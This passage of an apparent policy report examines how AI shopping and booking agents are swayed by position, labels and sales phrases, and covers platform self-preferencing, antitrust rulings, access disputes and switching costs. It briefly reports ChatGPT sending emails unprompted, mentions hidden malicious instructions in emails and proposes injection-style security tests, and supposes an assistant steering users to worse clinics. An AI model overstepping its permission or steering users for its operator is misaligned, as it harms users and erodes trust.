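*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents choose from the products shown to them. A simulated shop displayed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. An agent looked at the page and bought one item. For each of eight product categories, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels so that they could separate the effect of a product's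 position from the effect of its quality.

They described the agents' choices with a conditional logit model, which is common in research on consumers. Each product i has a score U, and the agent picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score. This multiplied its odds of being chosen by exp(1.224), or 3.4, so a product with a 10% chance in the bottom row would have a 27% chance in the top one. A higher price lowered the score by 1.623 times the increase in the logarithm of the price. A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore charge exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.13 times as much and sell just as often.

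| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price increase offset by a place in the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Preferred columns | The middle two | The first | The third and fourth |
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" label, if 10% without it | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Chance with a "Sponsored" label, if 10% without it | 9% | 8% | 8% |

Position still affected the agents' choices when they were told to ignore it. It also affected them when the web page was replaced with a plain list of product data, which is closer to how an assistant might receive open slots from a booking network. With the list, moving a product from eighth place to first made Claude Sonnet 4 about seven times as likely to choose it.

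Agents were slightly less likely to choose listings labelled "Sponsored" and much more likely to choose those labelled "Overall Pick", although the researchers had assigned both labels at random. A company that owns both the platform and a clinic could give its clinic a label like "Overall Pick" without paying anyone or calling it an advertisement.

Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one while Allouah and colleagues were doing their research, which let them see the effect of an update. The products stayed the same, but the best-selling office lamp changed and one Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The model went from slightly favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. A clinic could likewise lose patients after an update, even if its care hadn't changed and nobody intended it.

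### What a sales phrase is worth

Sellers can also influence agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite the description of one product in each category, using only its real features. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but about a quarter produced significant gains, the largest nearly 24 percentage points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence in money. They showed AI models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sales phrase to one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If this took a 13% increase, the phrase was worth as much to the seller as a 13% discount. The experiment included 113,472 trials.

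| Phrase added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

The price test revealed some differences that did not show up at equal prices. GPT-4o chose the product with the low-stock warning in 95% of trials when prices were equal, but a price increase of less than 2% was enough to make it switch. The claim about buyers keeping their headphones led GPT-4o to choose that product in only 72% of trials at equal prices, but the preference lasted through a much larger increase.

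GPT-4o chose the first of the two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the phrases gave little basis for choosing. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first option about 97% of the time. An auditor who always listed the operator's clinic first could easily mistake this order effect for a preference for that clinic, so a fair test has to use both orders.

Being first mattered much less here than in the simulated shop. For price-sensitive models, it offset a price difference of at most 3.2%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini. Position probably mattered less because the two products were otherwise identical, so the cheaper one was an obvious choice. Clinics differ in many ways, and patients often can't see their prices in advance, so position might matter more when choosing a clinic. Buecheler and colleagues tested only consumer electronics and appliances, and they say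 their results may not cover services.

Speed can have a similar effect to position. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that the customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, and that a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A bundle's own clinic could benefit from this preference even under neutral rules, because its calendar is part of the same system and it can reply immediately.

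### When the platform sells the top places

Affonso used a computer simulation of six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent to study what happens when sellers and a platform both learn to profit from agents' habits. The agent followed a formula, and the simulation used no AI models. In the formula, a product's appeal was its quality minus its price, plus a bonus for things like a high position or persuasive wording. Affonso based these bonuses on earlier experiments, including those of Allouah and colleagues.

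The sellers chose how hard to push their descriptions and how much to bid for position, while the platform chose how much those bids counted in its ranking. Each side learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso repeated the simulation 100 times.

| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only, while the platform ranks by quality | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
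| Both | −37.1% |

When sellers acted alone, consumers ended up slightly better off, because the best sellers earned the most and could spend more on their descriptions. Once the platform sold its top places, low-quality sellers could buy them, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", because the platform and sellers together harm consumers without any agreement that an antitrust authority could punish.

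In separate runs, Affonso fixed the weight the platform gave to bids. Sellers' persuasion still helped consumers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking. It did serious harm only when the platform ignored quality altogether. If real markets worked like this, regulators could tolerate some paid placement as long as quality still affected the ranking.

The size of the harm depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives to position. Position alone produced a loss of 29.4%, most of the total, but Affonso assumed that it mattered 8 to 10 times as much as differences in quality and price. The small advantage of first place in Buecheler and colleagues' experiment suggests that this weight is too high for at least some models and products. The simulation is more convincing as evidence that the platform has more power than the sellers, because persuasive sellers could do little damage until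 the platform changed its ranking.

### Advertisements inside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026. By April, the price of a thousand views had fallen from $60 to $25, and advertisers could instead pay $3 to $5 per click, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that Perplexity dropped its own advertising tests early in the year for fear of losing users' trust, and that Anthropic announced in February that it would keep Claude free of advertisements.

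OpenAI says advertisers can't change what ChatGPT recommends because separate systems write its answers and place the advertisements. A second company told the French authority much the same about its own agent, but the authority heard no similar assurance about partnerships. A partner might supply the list of clinics or the booking system that the assistant depends on, which makes it harder to keep the partner's interests out of the answer.

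EU law requires online platforms to label advertisements and identify the advertiser. A label may be less clear in a conversation than on a web page. The authority describes a format, still being tested, in which clicking an advertisement starts a chat with the advertiser. A user could mistake that chat for more of the assistant's own advice.

Labels also do nothing about self-preferencing. If an assistant recommends its owner's clinic, no outside company has paid for the recommendation, so the operator may see nothing to label.

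### What happened with Google Shopping

Google Shopping, a price-comparison service, is the best-known case of a platform steering people to its own product. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 after finding that Google put the service in a prominent box at or near the top of its search results. Google's ranking software, which did not apply to its own service, pushed rival comparison sites down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page.

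The Commission found that the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary search results, while the top result on the second page received about 1%. After certain demotions, traffic to some rival sites fell suddenly by 85% in Britain, 80% in France and up to 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany during the conduct. Improvements to the service may explain some of that growth, but they would hardly explain such sudden losses at rival sites.

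Google lost its first appeal in 2021, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed its final one on 10 September 2024. The Autorité de la concurrence now cites that judgment in its discussion of companies that build AI agents into their existing services. The court held that a dominant company may sometimes favour its own products, but that Google had broken the law given its dominance in search, how much its rivals relied on it for traffic, and the way it had discriminated against them.

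The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals equally but let it decide how. From September 2017, rival comparison services could bid against Google Shopping for places in the box. More of them appeared there, but they had to pay, and most clicks went to shops instead of the rivals' sites. In 2019 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said these rivals were still getting little traffic.

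An auction for places in an assistant's answer could have the same weakness. Even if all clinics followed the same rules, an independent clinic's bid would be a real expense, while a clinic owned by the assistant's operator would be paying its own parent company.

Steering by an assistant could also be harder to prove. The Commission's evidence included about 1.7 billion search queries, and anyone who suspected Google of demoting a site could run a search and count the pages of results that came before it. Investigators would need an assistant's private records to see what it retrieved and left out. Even with better evidence, the Google case took almost 14 years from the start of the formal investigation in 2010 to the final judgment.

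### Why an assistant may still choose better

Without an assistant, people with a sore throat don't compare clinics very carefully. They may call the nearest one or click on the first search result. An assistant can check opening hours, insurance and ratings at dozens of clinics in the time it takes a person to find one phone number. This could help good clinics that few people know about. One operator told the French authority that agents give small shops a fairer chance, because an agent looks for the product that best fits the request. The operator has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible.

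Some common sales tricks also fail with agents. Those in the simulated shop counted advertising against a product. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, warnings about low stock added almost nothing to the price the models would pay, and Claude Sonnet avoided products that carried them. GPT-4o gave almost no weight to a recommendation from audio experts when it appeared on a coffee machine.

A clear instruction also helps. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and said that the user was sensitive to price, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81% to 165%, depending on the model. The "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. A patient who asks for the cheapest clinic with a rating above 4.5 may therefore be harder to steer than one who asks for a good clinic. But the instruction can only help the assistant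 choose among the clinics it has retrieved.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of some kinds. When one product was 1% cheaper than seven identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it 64% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4 missed a slightly better-rated product 29% of the time, up from 7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better at comparing options. The reversal in Gemini's preferences is a good reason to test those models before assuming that the old biases have either persisted or disappeared.

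### Tests with doctors

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) directly tested how AI models choose between doctors. They gave the models five invented family doctors at a time and asked which one a patient should book. The patient was new in town, had a chronic condition, or was uninsured. They randomly varied each doctor's rating, reviews, fee, experience, hospital ties, name and place in the list, among other details. Seven models gave 40,068 usable answers.

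Ratings and fees mattered most. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 increased the chance of selection by 31.4 percentage points, while raising the fee from $90 to $190 a visit reduced it by 20 points. The higher rating was therefore worth as much as a $157 cut in the fee. First place in the list added about 2 points, equivalent to an $11 cut. This advantage is far smaller than the top row's in the simulated shop, and a patient would usually gain from choices that depend mainly on ratings and fees.

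The doctors' names also affected selection. Female names raised the chance of being selected by 2.5 points compared with male names. Names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor raised it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with names that suggested a White doctor. Gender or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons the models gave. Asking an assistant to explain its choice is therefore a poor way to detect improper influence, and repeating the request with one detail changed is much more informative.

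Gillani and Baig tested GPT-4o mini and six small models that anyone can download, all much weaker than the leading assistants. They also gave 50 choices to each of four newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, but left these results out of the main analysis because they had collected them under different conditions.

A second healthcare study, *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), examined how retrieval affects AI models' recommendations of local providers, including doctors, nursing homes and hospitals. It checked every recommended name against official registers. Models that could not search the web were more likely to recommend providers that did not exist. This problem was worse for individual doctors and nursing homes than for hospitals, probably because more has been written about hospitals online. Web search also shifted recommendations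 towards providers with better ratings and cleaner records.

Search therefore seems to help patients, but it also gives whoever controls it influence over which doctors patients hear about. Neither study tested whether an operator favours its own clinics. Researchers could test for this by giving Amazon's assistant pairs of similar clinics, only one of which belongs to One Medical, and swapping their prices, ratings and available appointments. If One Medical still came first more often than those details could explain, that would be direct evidence of steering.

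## Who controls access to phones, accounts and services

Even an assistant that compares clinics fairly must run properly on the patient's phone, get into the patient's accounts and use websites whose owners may not want it there. Phone makers, messaging services and shops control this access, and several have their own assistants to promote. By late 2026, European regulators had ordered Google and Meta to give rival assistants access. American judges had stopped Google from buying exclusive placement and had declined to treat a shopping agent's access as hacking, but neither ruling gave people a right to use an agent in their own accounts.

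### Three permissions

To arrange treatment for a sore throat, an independent assistant needs permission from at least three kinds of company.

| Permission | Who can refuse it | What the assistant can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| A place on the device | The maker of the phone's operating system, usually Apple or Google | Respond to a spoken command, read the calendar, press buttons in other apps |
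| Entry to the user's accounts | The company that runs the account, such as a messaging service or an online pharmacy | See past orders, send a message, pay with a stored card |
| Acceptance by the supplier | Each clinic, shop or booking network | Book the appointment or buy the medicine |

No company controls phones, accounts and services together. Google makes Android and runs Gmail, but Gemini still reaches many clinics through Zocdoc. Amazon runs a shop and a pharmacy, but most people open its app on a phone with Apple's or Google's software. Even so, a single refusal of access can keep a rival out. An assistant that can find a clinic and read the patient's calendar saves the patient little trouble if the clinic's website blocks it from booking the appointment.

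### Defaults and the Google search case

In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion to phone makers, browser companies and mobile networks, largely to make its search engine the default. Users could change the setting, but most did not. These payments became central evidence in *United States v. Google*, which the Justice Department filed in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through exclusive contracts for default positions, which covered about half of all American searches.

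Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple chose another default. Microsoft's Bing, which has a small share of searches overall, handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. People who stick with Edge may be unusually reluctant to change settings, so the Edge figure probably exaggerates the effect of defaults. Google's estimate is stronger evidence because the company had billions of dollars at stake.

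Defaults may matter even more for assistants. Srinivasan points out on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that a button or a spoken phrase selects an assistant before the user has compared any. Someone who holds down the side button and says "my throat hurts" may not notice that they had a choice of assistant.

Mehta set out the remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. He also banned exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He included the AI products so that Google could not use the same kind of contract to dominate assistants. A phone maker can therefore take Google's money to promote Gemini and still install a competing assistant.

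Google can still pay to be the default, although the court later limited such deals to one year. A new assistant would have to outbid one of the richest companies in the world every year, so the remedy helps large rivals more than small ones. Srinivasan notes that the remedy also doesn't cover how an assistant chooses or presents its answers. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, so a higher court could still overturn the ruling or toughen the remedies.

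### The EU's order to open Android

A rival assistant can be installed on a phone, and even set as the default, but still work badly if Android reserves important functions for Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share those functions under the Digital Markets Act, which covers Android because the Commission has designated it. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that users would be able to wake their preferred assistant by voice, as they now can with "Hey Google", and have it carry out tasks in other apps.

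Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, describes 11 features, which the order splits into two groups.

| | Six features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Background data from the microphone, camera and screen | Central access to apps' data; operating apps through simulated taps and typing |
| Who can use them | Any outside app, with the user's consent | Services that meet objective conditions, which Google's own services must also meet |
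| Certification | Not required | Google or an approved independent body may certify the service, but users can waive this on their own phone |

Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and provide access by July 2027. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future* (2026), EU regulation covers about 427 million iPhones and Android phones. Siddiqui reports that 60% of users have Android. If the same share of these phones run Android, the order would affect roughly 256 million phones. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court.

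An AI assistant that can simulate taps on a phone's screen could help someone with a sore throat by opening the clinic's app, finding an appointment and pressing the booking button. The same ability could let a bad assistant empty the person's bank account.

Google says the order gives outside apps deep access to the system while bypassing protections that phone makers normally check. It also warns that scammers could exploit the right to waive certification. This is plausible, since a caller pretending to be from a bank could talk a worried customer through installing an assistant, then tell them to skip the certification check.

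Privacy is an argument for opening phones to rival assistants as well as for keeping them closed. Someone who distrusts Google may prefer an assistant that collects less data or processes it on the phone, but that assistant can't compete without access to the same calendar and apps as Google's Gemini. Google also has a commercial reason to describe its rivals as dangerous, and Gemini faces many of the same attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in emails.

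However, each new assistant gives one more company the ability to read private messages. A permission screen can explain why an app wants to use the microphone, but an ordinary user can't judge how safely the company will store the recordings. Other people in the room may not have agreed to be recorded. Bologa also cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue".

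Bologa proposes giving every assistant, including Google's Gemini, the same practical tests before it gains access. An assistant asked to move a meeting might receive a malicious invitation, lose permission to read the calendar halfway through, or face an attempt to send data to a service the user never approved. This seems a good way to separate real security concerns from self-interest, because Google couldn't use a test to exclude rivals if Gemini also failed it.

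The order follows this principle for only five of the features. An assistant may need a certificate to tap the screen but not to read everything that appears on it, including medical messages and one-time passwords. Google's objection is therefore strongest for the six features without certification. The Commission refused to restrict those six features, reasoning that rivals need the same access as Google's own services, but it left Google free to ask again.

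Apple responded differently to the Digital Markets Act, announcing in June 2026 that it would not launch its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Europeans lose a product, which is a real drawback of the law. But Apple may also benefit from waiting. The law requires it to share with competitors the features that its own services use, so if Siri AI has no special access in Europe, competitors presumably have nothing new to ask for.

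### Meta and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

A company can also reach people through a messaging app they already have. For a while, WhatsApp users could chat with ChatGPT and other assistants as if they were contacts. In October 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from the app's interface for businesses starting in January 2026, but it kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app.

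The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December, and Meta later offered to readmit rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to give them free access until the investigation ends, as Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported. Such interim measures are unusual and are meant to prevent serious damage to competition before regulators reach a final decision.

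Meta argued that it had built the connection for businesses to message their customers, and that chatbots strained it. It also said that people can easily find assistants in app stores, on websites and in their phones' operating systems, so WhatsApp is not an important way to reach these assistants.

The first argument could justify a limit on traffic or a charge that covers Meta's costs, but it hardly requires a ban. The second is fairly strong for ChatGPT, which has a huge audience outside WhatsApp. It is weaker for a new, little-known assistant, or for users who do almost everything on their phones through WhatsApp.

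A fee could exclude rivals nearly as well as a ban. At five cents a message, the operator of a chatbot that sent 20 messages about a sore throat would owe Meta €1, which is a lot for a free service. Meta AI could send the same messages without Meta paying another company. The Commission's order removes this difference for now, but it also makes Meta carry competitors' traffic for free before anyone has proved that Meta broke the law. The Google Shopping case took almost 14 years, so the Commission had good reason not to wait.

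### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

The main American dispute over access to accounts is between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had made a similar request about a year earlier, and that Perplexity had agreed at first but started again with Comet.

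In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's agent and putting customers' data at risk. It pointed out that Perplexity's terms allowed the company to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. It also said that Comet made shopping worse, for example because customers couldn't add a product to a delivery that was already being prepared.

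Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Perplexity replied that login details stayed on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025). SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue could be at stake, because people who shop through an agent see fewer ads. That gives Amazon a reason to oppose even a perfectly safe agent, though its security complaint could still be valid.

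Amazon's lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon could cite in its support a 2016 case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled that a platform could withdraw an outside company's access even if users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents.

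On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's agent from making purchases on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the company also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way. But the judge gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit for help. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

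### Who "accesses" a website

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how much depended on the way Comet works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The user's browser loads a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
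4. Those servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
5. The user's browser carries out the click and contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this process. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. An assistant is a tool, however advanced, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason.

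The court said that *Power Ventures* had mostly concerned authorisation and had simply assumed that the company itself gained access. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

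Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

### What the ruling left undecided

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they sent the case back to the lower court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers. An agent that keeps working while the user's phone is off would probably need to do this, so the law currently favours a less convenient design.

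Contract law leaves a larger gap, because the court said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the hacking law in 2022, but later that year the district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages. Perplexity could likewise lose under Amazon's terms of service, even with a win under the hacking law.

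If users are the ones who access Amazon's site, the company could in theory close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses this problem in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Strong rights for website owners could force people to research every site's rules before using an agent, but weak rights would make it harder for owners to stop hostile traffic.

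Amazon soon turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if the statement was about how those servers connect to Amazon, because the August ruling depended on how they connect.

When Amazon started blocking Meta's AI shopping agent, Muse, users saw a message saying an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without being able to see them. Days later, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's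 agents too.

Asking agents to identify themselves seems reasonable, and Zocdoc also requires it. But Amazon went further and asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. It compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's own Buy For Me feature lets people shop from other brands inside its app, so by the same principle those brands should be able to refuse Amazon.

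The ruling gave Perplexity a defence against a hacking claim but did not require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. A person with a sore throat can ask Muse to book a doctor through Zocdoc, but has to go to Amazon themselves to buy throat lozenges.

### A right to delegate

*Power Ventures* let a platform overrule its users on access to their accounts, while the Comet decision left the question mostly to contracts and technical blocks. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who ought to decide. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent do what the holder may already do by hand. The user remains the account holder, can withdraw the authority at any time, and gains no new privileges from it.

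A right to take data elsewhere does not include a right to have an assistant act on the user's behalf. For example, a pharmacy could send a patient's prescription history to an assistant and still forbid the assistant to order a refill.

The economic argument concerns investments that people make before they know whether they will get access. For example, an agent that handles repeat prescriptions at one online pharmacy might save each patient $18 worth of trouble and cost its maker $7 per patient to adapt to that pharmacy. If the pharmacy can refuse access, the agent needs the cooperation of the maker, the pharmacy and the patient, who might share the $18 equally. The maker would get $6 back after spending $7, so it never builds the agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

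If patients have a right to use the agent, the pharmacy can't demand a share. The patient and the maker get $9 each, which leaves the maker a $2 profit. But if a careless agent causes $4 of fraud at the pharmacy that $1 of extra security would prevent, the maker has no reason to spend the dollar, because it doesn't bear the loss. Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", which would protect only agents that pass a safety check.

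| Who decides | Maker's profit | Patient's gain | Pharmacy's loss | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The patient | $2 | $9 | $4 | $7 |
| The patient, if the agent passes a check | $1 | $9 | $0 | $10 |

The equal shares of the $18 follow the Shapley value, the rule in Zhang and Xu's model, though other splits are possible. Under this rule, each party receives the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the parties could join. In the model, each party also chooses how much to invest. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification reduced the losses from both hold-up and unsafe agents, but they say the simulations don't estimate the effects of any real dispute.

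The pharmacy gains nothing in this example, even from a safe agent. That matters because platforms also invest in fraud checks, customer reviews and secure payments. Advertising pays for some of this work, but agents may skip the advertisements. A small fee on each agent's order could replace the lost income, but if the platform alone sets the fee, it can make it too high for agents to pay.

Certification has a similar weakness, because a platform that certifies its competitors' agents can delay them, change the standard or fail them for trivial faults. Partly for this reason, the Android order allows independent certifiers and requires Google to meet the same conditions. A right to delegate would need both protections to be effective against a company with its own assistant.

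The right balance also depends on the account. Zhang and Xu think the case for delegation is stronger in shopping, where the agent mostly uses its owner's information, than in messaging, where it also reads what friends and relatives have written. Repeat prescriptions are closer to shopping in this respect, but an error could hurt someone. A sensible rule might let a certified agent request a refill while leaving the pharmacist free to question the request or ask to speak to the patient.

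### Do agents open closed platforms or replace them?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that AI agents will make it very hard for platforms to remain walled gardens, which keep their users and data away from other services. Connecting two services used to require programmers, documentation and the cooperation of both owners. An agent can translate between the services' data formats, and use an ordinary web page if a service's owner offers no other connection.

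Agents have quickly become better at using websites. On WebArena, a test of multi-step tasks on realistic websites, the best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. A small clinic with an old online form could therefore become available to every assistant without paying for new software, and patients could compare it with clinics in a large bundle.

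Website owners can still try to block AI agents that are technically able to use their sites. Marro and Torr themselves describe a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that leads suspected AI crawlers into a maze of nonsense pages. Amazon's campaign against agents makes their claim that openness is "effectively unavoidable" look premature. Comet worked well enough on Amazon to prompt a lawsuit, which suggests that the obstacle was permission rather than technical ability.

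Openness to agents could also create a new kind of closed platform. Marro and Torr share Colville's concern that the maker of a widely used agent could gain power over suppliers and favour its commercial partners. They recommend open-source agents and records of which services an agent considered. These measures would make favouritism easier to detect, but they wouldn't help much if the phone gave its maker's own agent better access.

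The effects are likely to differ between large and small suppliers. In November 2025 Amazon barred two OpenAI tools that fetch and search live web pages. According to OpenAI research cited in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), these tools help answer around 50 million shopping queries a day. Amazon could give up that audience because so many people go straight to its store. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon began putting its own assistant in the store's search bar by default.

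An independent pharmacy that depends on one agent for its customers can't easily shut that agent out. Agents may therefore gain access to small suppliers first, while the largest platforms stay closed and build their own agents. A right to delegate would correct some of this imbalance because it would apply to Amazon as well as to the pharmacy. But unless rival agents also get equal access to phones, Apple and Google would be best placed to benefit from every account the law opened.

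## Whether users can leave and rivals can grow

People can switch AI assistants fairly easily if they only use them to ask questions. Switching gets harder once an assistant holds their history and can use their accounts, and its supplier can then charge more or offer less without losing those users. Three companies have most of the market, although their shares have shifted quickly and rival models are close in quality. A new firm can launch an assistant without much money, but it may struggle to reach enough users to cover its running costs.

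### What a user leaves behind

After a year of arranging someone's healthcare, an assistant might have a record that the person is allergic to penicillin, prefers evening appointments and dislikes video calls. It can sign in to their pharmacy account and pay with their card. Only some of this information and access is easy to move to another assistant.

| What builds up | Can the user take it along? | What the user has to do again |
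|---|---|---|
| Remembered facts and preferences | Mostly, as text | Check that nothing important is missing |
| Past conversations | Often, as a file | Find out whether the new assistant can make use of it |
| Medical records | Yes, because clinics keep the originals | Give the new assistant permission to fetch them |
| Linked accounts | No | Sign in to each one and set its permissions |
| Stored payment card | Usually not | Enter the card again |
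| Corrected habits | Only those that someone can put into words | Correct the same mistakes again |
| Trust | No | Try the new assistant on small errands first |

Suppliers have an interest in making it easy to join them. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a ready-made request to paste into their old assistant. The old assistant writes out the information it has about them, and they copy the answer into Claude. Google offered a very similar tool for Gemini in France by early May.

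The Autorité de la concurrence pointed out in its July opinion that these tools depend on the cooperation of the old supplier, which could instruct its assistant to refuse. They also suit people who switch completely, but not those who want to keep two assistants up to date. In healthcare, if the written summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the user may not notice until the new assistant suggests a prescription request.

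Organisations have more to redo when they switch. A clinic that changes AI assistants may have to retrain its staff, connect the new assistant to its software and repeat its security checks. It may also have signed a multi-year contract.

### What a switching cost is worth to the supplier

Suppose leaving an assistant costs a user $120, counting both the time it takes and the value of the lost history. An equally good rival charges less, and the user looks two years ahead. Moving saves the user twice the yearly difference in price, so it is worthwhile only if

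2 × (present price − rival's price) > $120

The present supplier can therefore charge up to $60 a year more than the rival. If portability, the ability to take data and settings along in usable form, cuts the cost of leaving to $30, the supplier can charge at most $15 a year more. A user who looks only one year ahead would accept twice the extra charge in each case.

A free assistant can take the $60 in other ways. For example, twelve times a year it could send the user to a clinic that suits them slightly less well, losing them $5 a visit. It could also show more advertisements or answer more slowly.

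Users who can leave easily sometimes protect the rest from higher prices. Suppose a supplier charges all of its 1,000 users the same price. Switching would cost $120 for the 200 users with long medical histories and $30 for the other 800. If the supplier charges $15 a year more than its rival, it keeps everyone and earns an extra $15,000 a year. If it charges $60 more, it keeps only the 200 and earns an extra $12,000, so the smaller increase is more profitable. The larger increase becomes more profitable once more than a quarter of users have long histories. With 300 such users, for example, it would earn an extra $18,000.

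It also fails if the supplier can set individual prices or offer discounts only to people who seem likely to leave. An assistant that manages someone's diabetes can estimate fairly well how hard it would be for them to start again elsewhere.

### Cheap at first, dearer later

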